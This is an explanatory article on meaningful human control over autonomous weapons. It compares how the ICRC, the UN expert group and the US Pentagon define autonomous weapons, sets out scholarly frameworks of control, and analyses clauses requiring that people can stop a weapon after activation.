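# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons: Stopping Them, Supervising Them and Setting Their Limits

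## Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. These three tasks are its critical functions. To engage a target means to apply force to it, and each application of force to one target is one engagement. A weapon that flies and steers itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person selects its target. Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts even mines as autonomous weapons, along with more complex machinery such as the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

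Governments, militaries and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how much control people must keep over weapons that choose their own targets. The standard is usually called meaningful human control. It requires people to have enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force, but exactly what that means is disputed.

Much of the dispute takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, according to ThePrint, and have left the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts, where national delegations negotiate the wording. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted the elements of a possible instrument. The text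 is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November a review conference gave the group two more years and left open whether a binding treaty will follow, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is an unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until its sensors detect a suitable target, then dives into it. Some of these munitions seek radars, and people are involved only in the early stages of using one.

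Before launch, a commander decides to attack the enemy's air-defence radars in a certain district. Engineers or the crew load a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target, in this case the signal of one type of radar. The crew may also limit where and for how long the munition searches. They then activate and launch it. After launch, the receiver picks up a signal, the software compares it with the profile, and the munition dives if the match is close enough. Other weapons measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, but the ICRC describes the same mechanism for all of them, in which information from the environment triggers the strike.

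Activation is therefore the point after which no person chooses the particular target. Suppose that three radars of the right type stand in the district. At launch the crew knows that it is attacking radars of this type, but not which of the three the munition will hit, when, or what will be next to the radar by then. One may have moved into a schoolyard since launch. Unlike a soldier who aims a missile at a radar in view, the crew of the loitering munition has only a description, which several objects may fit, possibly including some that nobody thought of.

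The ICRC objects to saying that such a weapon makes a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack. This is a sound point about responsibility. "Choose" and "select" are shorthand for comparing sensor readings with a stored description. But the words do mark a real change, because the result of that comparison determines who or what the weapon hits.

### Where the definition stops

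A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target and fires, even if from a great distance. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. It may rank buildings by priority, but a person decides whether to attack any of them. The ICRC treats these "decision support systems" as a separate subject, and it also leaves out weapons whose autonomy is confined to navigation or to locking on to a target that a person has already defined.

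The UN definition is similar but more densely worded. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. It defines a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the expert group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how he understood it. The United Nations has published the session only as an automatic transcript, which is not an official record, but two of his clarifications are clear enough.

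The first concerns capability. According to the chair, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A gun with manual and automatic modes would therefore seem to fall under the definition even when the crew fires it by hand. A manufacturer also could not exempt a weapon by declaring that it had built it for something else.

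The other clarification concerns weapons that receive a group of targets instead of a single one. The chair distinguished between giving the system a group that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation they have identified, and giving it only a class of targets. If the system determines which members of a class to engage, it remains an autonomous weapon. An officer who sends munitions against a column of vehicles she has located has determined the group, while an officer who orders attacks on any tank of a certain type in a valley has specified only a class. The distinction seems less clear for a large formation spread over a wide area, where people may have "determined" the group without having seen most of its members.

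Sari himself worries about the word "combination". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that is useful to a weapon but not necessary for it. His example is a military weather station, which may send data to a missile battery that can fire without them. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it, with some reason. The difference between the two wordings hardly matters for a single gun or munition. In a modern network, however, one sensor may detect an object, a program elsewhere may analyze the data, and whichever launcher is closest may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. Read literally, the definition could then cover sensors and programs that are not weapons, simply because they can contribute to a strike. Software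 that counts as decision support when an officer reads its output might become part of an autonomous weapon when the output goes straight to a launcher.

### What the operator does

The person's part varies a great deal from one type of weapon to another, as three types show:

- A ship's close-in defence gun fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched on its automatic mode; an operator watches and can halt the firing.
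- With a radar-seeking loitering munition, the crew chooses the type of radar and the search area, launches the munition and leaves the rest to its sensors.
- With a drone that completes its last stretch without a link, the pilot flies to the target and marks it, and the drone steers itself in even if jamming has cut the radio connection.

The drone is a borderline case. If it can only follow the object the pilot marked, it is locking on to a pre-defined target and is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. A version whose software can search for another vehicle after losing the first is an autonomous weapon, though the two may look identical from the outside.

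The operator's role differs among these examples. An approving operator must consent before the weapon can engage, and is commonly said to be "in the loop". A supervising operator, who is "on the loop", watches a weapon that will engage unless the operator stops it. Some weapons have neither kind of operator. After launch, nobody approves the engagement, and nobody is both watching the weapon and able to stop it. Examples include mines and loitering munitions without a working link to their crew.

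Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems, and warns that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. The American definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and expressly includes those that an operator can override. A weapon is therefore still autonomous if an operator only supervises it, but not if it really cannot fire without an operator's approval.

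American policy also does not require an operator's approval. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) points out that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement, but the directive that governs autonomous weapons does not contain one.

The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, that many of the weapons are stationary, and that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. In most cases, civilians are absent from the area or the military takes measures to keep them out. Mines are the major exception, and states restricted them, and later banned anti-personnel mines, because of the harm to civilians. The ICRC also says this restraint is weakening as armed forces invest in swarms, AI for targeting and loitering munitions for offensive use. It is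 hard to establish how far this has gone because, as Anews notes, public information often does not reveal what part people played in a given attack.

### Rules that bind people

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to an armed conflict fight, already applies to all of these weapons. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows a party to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying that the target is military.

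All three are addressed to people. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the expert group (the GGE on LAWS, in UN shorthand), puts obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The US Department of Defense likewise requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to comply with the law of war. There is little disagreement about this, at least on paper.

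A person must apply the rules, but no person chooses the target after the weapon is activated. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is manageable for some targets. An enemy submarine of a known type remains a military objective from one hour to the next, and a merchant ship is not very likely to match its signature. The judgment is harder for a utility truck that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may drive the same model and the truck stops being a lawful target when the soldiers give it back. It is harder still for people, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to aim one.

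Proportionality is hard to judge for the same reason. The number of civilians near a target depends on where and when the strike takes place, and the military value of destroying the target changes as the battle moves on, so the user knows neither for certain when activating the weapon. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and limits the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

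Russia draws the opposite conclusion. Its delegation told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, according to another automatic transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also claimed that the weapons offer big advantages from the point of view of humanitarian law, but gave no evidence in its statement. The ICRC's examples suggest that any such advantage would depend heavily on the kind of target and on how much can change between activation and strike, though they do not refute the claim for every weapon.

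The delegations agree less about human control than they seem to. The expert group's final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes this point but considers the text otherwise badly weakened. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. Russia calls human control important and wants each state to decide what form it takes. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that control does not mean constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The word "control" can cover all these positions only because it leaves two questions open. The first is what people must be able to do with a weapon that selects its own targets: approve each engagement, stop the weapon, confine it, or understand it well enough to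 answer for the result. The second is whether they must be able to do this at the moment of each strike or at some earlier point.

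## What makes human control meaningful

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had published a doctrine note about unmanned aircraft that search an area for a certain type of target and report what they find. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

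The two statements are compatible, and this troubled Article 36, a British organization that works on the law and policy of weapons. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate. The organization wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack, and it named three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reasons for targeting a particular object, and the effects the weapon will have there. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive act. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

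### The person at the button

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give an example of human control that is not meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but replacing her with a wire would produce the same shots. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament in a briefing that control has to be more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

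Even with more information, an operator's consent adds little if she lacks the time or understanding to check what the system recommends. Suppose a screen replaces the bulb, showing a radar and recommending an attack on it. If the operator has two seconds, she cannot check the recommendation. If she has a minute but does not know that the sensor confuses this radar with a civilian model, she will probably check the wrong thing.

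A person can rely on a machine and still be in control, however. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and processors. Horowitz and Scharre consider him in control because he combines those readings with what he knows about the missile, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether to fire.

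Article 36 had asked for control "over individual attacks", but others soon dropped those words. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shortened phrase could refer to weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. For example, a navy that maintains a ship's gun and can switch it off can have excellent control over the gun as a system, while nobody on board controls which incoming object it hits next. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported control over individual attacks at an early UN meeting, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

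Campaigners also used the phrase "meaningful human control" to define the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control. By this definition, a weapon under meaningful human control is not fully autonomous. Under the ICRC and UN definitions, an autonomous weapon can still be under meaningful human control, so whether it is must be assessed for each weapon and each use.

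### Conditions for the weapon, the user and the attack

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, drew up a fuller list for the delegates to a UN meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, set out four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
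- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

A weapon's predictability depends partly on where it is used. One that behaves predictably on the open sea may not do so in a port, so engineers cannot certify it as predictable once and for all. "Timely" action means that a person starts the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Roff and Moyes let "timely" range from picoseconds to days and allow intervention by a human, another system or a process, so part of human control could consist of more automation.

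Roff and Moyes are stricter about attacks. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people must exercise legal judgment over each attack, at the tactical level. On their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by approving it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But the law does not limit how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. Roff and Moyes expect autonomous weapons to stretch the term until an army calls an afternoon's operations across a whole province a single attack, and they want the requirement of human control to prevent this. Their argument is somewhat circular, since they define human control in terms of individual attacks and then rely on it to limit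 what counts as an individual attack.

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use. At least 30 countries had supervised defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and many ordinary missiles cannot be recalled. They argue that a definition outlawing weapons nobody objects to will not be adopted and will miss whatever is new about autonomy. They conclude that meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control over its use is effective.

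Horowitz and Scharre expect accountability to follow from the other components, so they do not list it separately. They also allow people to share the work. One person may select the target and another release the weapon, each answering for their own part.

Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave out of their list any requirement that someone be able to recall the weapon. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, had demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a thrown rock. This is a good argument against requiring recall for every weapon, but a weaker one against requiring it for weapons that search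 for their targets. A rock lands within seconds near something the thrower picked out, whereas a searching munition may circle for two hours over a district while conditions there change, and nobody has picked out the radar it will hit.

Authors also disagree about how meaningful human control relates to existing law. Some treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey the law. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal without it. The second group has to explain what the existing rules miss. Horowitz and Scharre find three possible answers in the literature: accountability after a malfunction, moral responsibility for killing, and the danger that a faulty weapon will strike many wrong targets before anyone reacts.

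### Tracking and tracing

These lists name things that people should have, but they do not explain why those particular things amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tries to explain this with a theory from the debate about free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. They answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need on the street may recognize a good reason to go out and still be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's.

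Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its interface and its crew together as a process through which people act. They then restate the two conditions for this whole process.

Tracking is their name for the condition that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They follow the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and define tracking by what the system would do if things were different. For example, the system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would register children if they were present and would not register any if they were absent. It must also act on the difference as the responsible people's reasons require.

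Good results are therefore not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The classifier had been tracking the wrong property, and nobody could have seen this from its score. They ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability rather than perfection, and someone has to set that threshold for each purpose.

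Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in command of events when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

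The same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think that only the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because her training was too short. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but none of them meets the condition individually. A regulation that made the commander liable would allow courts to punish her, but it wouldn't give anyone control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders in 2018 could meet the condition, given how much they would need to know about the software, its vulnerability to tampering, the battlefield and their own operators.

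The definition requires only that the reasons a system must track be human, so they may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. Oddly, this means that if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, the weapon was under meaningful human control because it responded to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. Control in this sense makes her culpable but doesn't justify the attack. The framework has since needed repair, and Veluwenkamp (2022) spends half of *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* resolving an ambiguity in it.

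The theory also does not require a person to be close to the strike in time or space, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics who insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. They reject the claim that commanders keep control just by following NATO's targeting procedures, because a person can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They concluded that the robots of 2018 were not under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

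### One munition, three verdicts

None of these authors works through the following case, but their conditions give fairly definite answers about it. A commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars of one type. She sends a loitering munition to search a district for two hours and dive into the source of the first matching signal. Engineers have tested the munition thoroughly, the crew is well trained, and that morning's intelligence places three such radars in the district. The table covers variations in the setting and the radio link.

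| Setting | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, no link | Yes, if the two-hour limit counts as intervention | Yes | Yes, if the desert is reliably empty |
| Inhabited district, no link | No | Depends on what the commander knows at launch | No |
| Inhabited district, operator sees a picture and can abort | Yes, if she has time to act | Yes, if she can judge lawfulness | Yes, if she understands the munition and her responsibility |

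The accounts nearly agree about the munition in the desert. It responds only to a radio signal, but nothing else there matters morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give it a separate lane.

The two accounts differ over the inhabited district. Suppose that after ninety minutes the enemy moves a radar next to a school. The weapon could still attack it before a two-hour timer ends the search, so the timely intervention that Roff and Moyes require is missing. Horowitz and Scharre do not require it and consider instead what the commander could know at launch. On their account, her decision was informed and lawful if she had solid grounds to expect that the enemy would keep its radars away from houses all afternoon, but not if she was guessing.

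If no radar moves and the munition destroys one in an empty field, the weapon is still not under control according to the tracking condition, because it would also have attacked a radar next to a school. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this attack if the commander had good reason to expect no civilians nearby. The disagreement is over whether that expectation can replace a system that would respond to civilians if they were there. Existing law leans towards the commander's expectation, since it judges attackers by what they could reasonably foresee. But the commander relies on that expectation far more when a munition searches for two hours than when a shell lands within a minute.

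If the commander releases a dozen munitions over three districts, Roff and Moyes would also object that a single order may be covering several attacks. The other two accounts contain no such limit, though a larger area makes their requirements for information and responsiveness harder to meet.

### The American formula

The United States set its own standard in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012. The 2023 edition kept the central requirement that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

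The formula is looser than Article 36's in several ways. A commander can exercise judgment over the use of force before launch and have no influence on the weapon afterwards, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote with approval the view that "judgment" is the more passive word. "Appropriate levels" implies that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and may sometimes be small. The formula also applies to the use of force in general and doesn't mention individual attacks.

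However, the directive's 2012 edition attached safeguards to this standard. Horowitz and Scharre's list of them includes realistic testing, limits on operating time, procedures for deactivating the weapon, and training. Their own three components of meaningful human control are similar in substance, which suggests that the American objection to the term is partly about who defines it. Under the directive, the department itself judges whether a commander's decision to launch the radar-hunting munition involves an appropriate level of judgment.

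The directive's future became uncertain in 2026. In June President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story on the minor Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The deadline would have fallen in early September. No new edition has appeared publicly, so the 2023 text is the last known version. The Pentagon could have revised it without an announcement, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

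NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. The department could change the operator's role from approving actions to supervising them without amending the directive, as long as it considered the remaining human judgment appropriate.

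### "Context-appropriate" at the United Nations

The rolling text, the series of drafts on which the UN expert group worked from 2024, used another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It reads like a compromise because it combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term that Article 36 and its allies preferred. "Context-appropriate" avoids "meaningful" and resembles the American "appropriate levels".

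There was also a substantive reason for the qualifier "context-appropriate". Horowitz and Scharre had examined combat on the ground, in the air and at sea, and found that people exercised control differently in each. Soldiers entering a building decide in fractions of a second whether the person in front of them is a combatant. A pilot sent against a fixed target carries out a decision that lawyers, staff and commanders have already worked through. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire faster than its operator could approve each shot. Any fixed amount of human involvement would be too much for the ship's gun or too little for a munition over a town. A context-appropriate requirement can rise with the danger to civilians.

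Requiring control appropriate to the context can lower the requirement as well as raise it, and the phrase does not specify who assesses the context. A state could argue that very little control is appropriate in a fast-moving battle, although a hurried attack in a crowded place may most need a second check.

The principle that the group affirmed in September 2026 refers simply to human control and judgment, without a qualifier such as "meaningful", which specifies a quality of control, or "context-appropriate", which specifies a way of adjusting it. The affirmation ties control to legal compliance, which favors governments that see human control as a means of obeying existing law over those that regard it as a separate requirement. It also allows the looser readings of control that Russia and Turkey prefer.

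### Can so vague a phrase bind anyone?

If governments can agree on human control while disagreeing about almost everything it involves, the phrase may mean very little. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" risked becoming a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. At best it would shift the argument to what "meaningful" means, and at worst it would produce bad policy. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, each state would judge its control over its own weapons meaningful and report that it had complied, and other states would have no agreed test for challenging that report.

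The phrase's defenders accept much of this. Article 36 (2016) says it always presented meaningful human control as an approach to structuring the debate. Roff and Moyes think diplomats fixate on the word "meaningful", which only signals that policymakers still have to decide how much control is enough. They say this choice is political and that a technical definition could not settle it. Leaving the phrase open has also been useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini record in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even most delegations that did not explicitly endorse the requirement stressed the importance of human control. A precise text would probably have lost the support of many of them at the start.

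Defenders of the term can also point out that the rest of humanitarian law is full of similarly imprecise words. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, which protocols to the CCW itself define only as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. The ban on "excessive" civilian harm is no more exact, and Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can say at what point harm becomes excessive. These rules are still binding, and military manuals, training, legal advice and court judgments have given them content. Some attacks plainly violate them. Similarly, a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on plainly lacks meaningful control.

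The comparison holds only in part. Lawyers who argue about a feasible precaution usually have an attack to examine, with a place, a time and a person who gave the order. With an autonomous weapon, much of what matters is in the software, the test results and the limits set before launch, which governments rarely publish. Article 36 noted that Britain kept both its legal reviews of new weapons and its rules of engagement confidential. Practice may also weaken the standard. If armies routinely send munitions over towns for two hours without a link to an operator, a definition based on existing practice will count that as meaningful control. A treaty could guard against this by leaving the phrase open but adding some fixed rules, such as a maximum search time or a ban on targeting people.

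## The requirement that people can stop the weapon

One fixed rule that governments have discussed is that people must be able to stop a weapon after they have activated it. The most absolute version appears in a working paper in which China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they are always under human control, which means, among other things, that they "can be suspended by human beings at any time". They must also comply with humanitarian law. China proposed to regulate these weapons and to prohibit the unacceptable ones, which have five characteristics:

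- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes in its task or controls it from beginning to end.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to end its operation.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

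The ban would cover only weapons with all five features. In 2018 China had proposed the same features as its definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general, so the talks would not have covered a weapon that lacked one of them. In the 2022 paper, China uses them only to define the weapons it would ban.

### Between acceptable and unacceptable

Most weapons have only some of these characteristics. The radar-seeking loitering munition without a radio link, for example, has three of the five: it is lethal, nobody intervenes after launch, and nobody can end its flight. The ban does not cover it, because it attacks only one type of radar and does not learn in flight. But it does not qualify as acceptable either, because its crew cannot suspend it.

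A drifting contact mine has four of the five characteristics, since it explodes against a hospital ship as readily as against a destroyer, but it also falls outside the unacceptable class because it does not learn. An armed drone that learned in flight and could not receive any human order would fall outside it too if it attacked only tanks. China's paper does not explain what should happen to weapons in neither class. It asks states to adopt "tiered and categorized regulation" for the acceptable ones and leaves the specific measures to each country.

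Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so every weapon in China's unacceptable class is illegal today. The other four conditions can only narrow the class. It is also hard to see why an army would want a weapon that it could not stop, that killed indiscriminately and that kept acquiring unforeseen abilities.

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum makes a similar criticism in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute. He calls the line remarkably narrow and argues that it leaves out many capabilities China itself is developing. Weapons with these capabilities could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, especially in cluttered surroundings where their behavior is hard to predict. According to Mako, China kept the cumulative test unchanged through the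 expert group's 2025 sessions.

Chinese delegates told researchers who interviewed them that the definition was not narrow, because technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, particularly in advanced countries such as the United States. They may well be right about the technology, but lack of oversight is only part of the test, so a weapon with no oversight would still escape the ban if it could tell a tank from a bus.

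A ban on weapons that nobody has yet fielded can be worthwhile, and China cites a good precedent, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. However, that protocol bans any laser designed to blind people permanently, whether or not it can be stopped or can learn. A ban on the same pattern would prohibit all weapons with one objectionable feature, perhaps that they cannot be stopped. China has not proposed this, and such a ban would cover a great many existing weapons, including most torpedoes and artillery shells, unless it exempted them.

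### The duty to call off an attack

Attackers already have a duty to stop in some circumstances. Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol, adopted in 1977, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten law that also binds states outside the Protocol, contains a similar rule that each party must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

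Neither rule mentions equipment. Both apply when something "becomes apparent", which assumes that somebody is receiving information about the target, but neither specifies what that person must be able to do about it. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extended only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. State practice also supports this limit, since nobody considers artillery illegal just because its crews cannot call back a shell. The better reading is that the duty to cancel requires people to use whatever means of stopping an attack they have, but does not require them to have any.

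Other parts of Article 57 partly compensate for this. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and they must take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Suppose two commanders each send a munition to search the same district for two hours, one with a working link and the other without. After ninety minutes, a surveillance drone shows children gathering beside the only radar there. The commander with the link must abort. The other commander cannot, so the legal question concerns her earlier choice of weapon. If she had both types available and no military reason to prefer the one without a link, she probably failed to take a feasible precaution. If she had only the unlinked type, or if jamming would have made a link useless, she may have broken no rule, as long as she had good grounds at launch to expect no civilians near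 the target.

The duty applies to the attack, which may contain many engagements. If the commander has released twelve munitions and learns that one of the radars stands next to a school, she does not necessarily have to give up the other eleven strikes. But if her only stop command deactivates all twelve munitions, she can obey the law only by giving up those strikes too, and she will be more tempted to decide that the danger has not yet become "apparent". A command that can halt a single engagement makes the duty easier to perform.

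Norway raised the duty of constant care in the expert group's last week of talks. It objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a legal judgment before activation as sufficient, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway accepted that such a judgment may be enough in some cases, but said that in others the law requires a reassessment as circumstances change, and that people must then "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments".

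Singapore had objected earlier that afternoon to a similar Irish proposal, under which people would keep this capacity throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, which would leave a human no time to intervene meaningfully. Singapore thought the proposal came close to contradicting the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control. It said that where the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

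Singapore is right about the single interception, but the crew of an air-defence weapon can usually switch it off between engagements, for example if an airliner strays towards the area. That may be the only point at which the law requires a new judgment. The objection therefore counts against requiring that people can stop every engagement, but much less against requiring that they can stop the weapon.

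Pakistan's delegate argued that the existing duty leaves a gap because it requires care, a standard of conduct, rather than capacity, the ability to act. If the law demands only care, a diligent commander has met her obligation no matter what the weapon was able to do. Also, if a duty to stop binds only people who have a stop command, an army can satisfy it most easily by never installing one. A specific clause on deactivation could remove that poor incentive.

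### Four clauses compared

Governments have written several clauses on stopping autonomous weapons, which differ in who or what stops the weapon and in what triggers the stop. The American Directive 3000.09 has a clause for weapons that cannot complete their task as planned. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers all military AI. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The rolling text that the GGE on LAWS was discussing in December 2025 lists deactivation among the measures states should use to ensure human judgment and control.

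| Text | What stops the weapon | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | A person suspends it | At any time | Proposal; each state chooses its own measures |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | The weapon ends the engagement or obtains further input from an operator | When it cannot keep to the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended | Binding within the Pentagon |
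| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Safeguards, for example a means of disengaging or deactivating the system | When the system shows unintended behavior | Non-binding |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both | Deactivation "in a timely manner"; no time given for the mechanism | Draft, worded as "should" |

The American termination clause governs how the weapon is designed. For example, a munition that has two hours to find a radar and finds none must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The 2012 edition mentioned only the time frame, and the 2023 edition added the geographic area and other constraints. Under both versions, the weapon can comply with nobody watching. The clause also does not require the munition to stop if it finds the radar within its time limit and assigned area but next to a school, because it is still within the limits its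 commander set.

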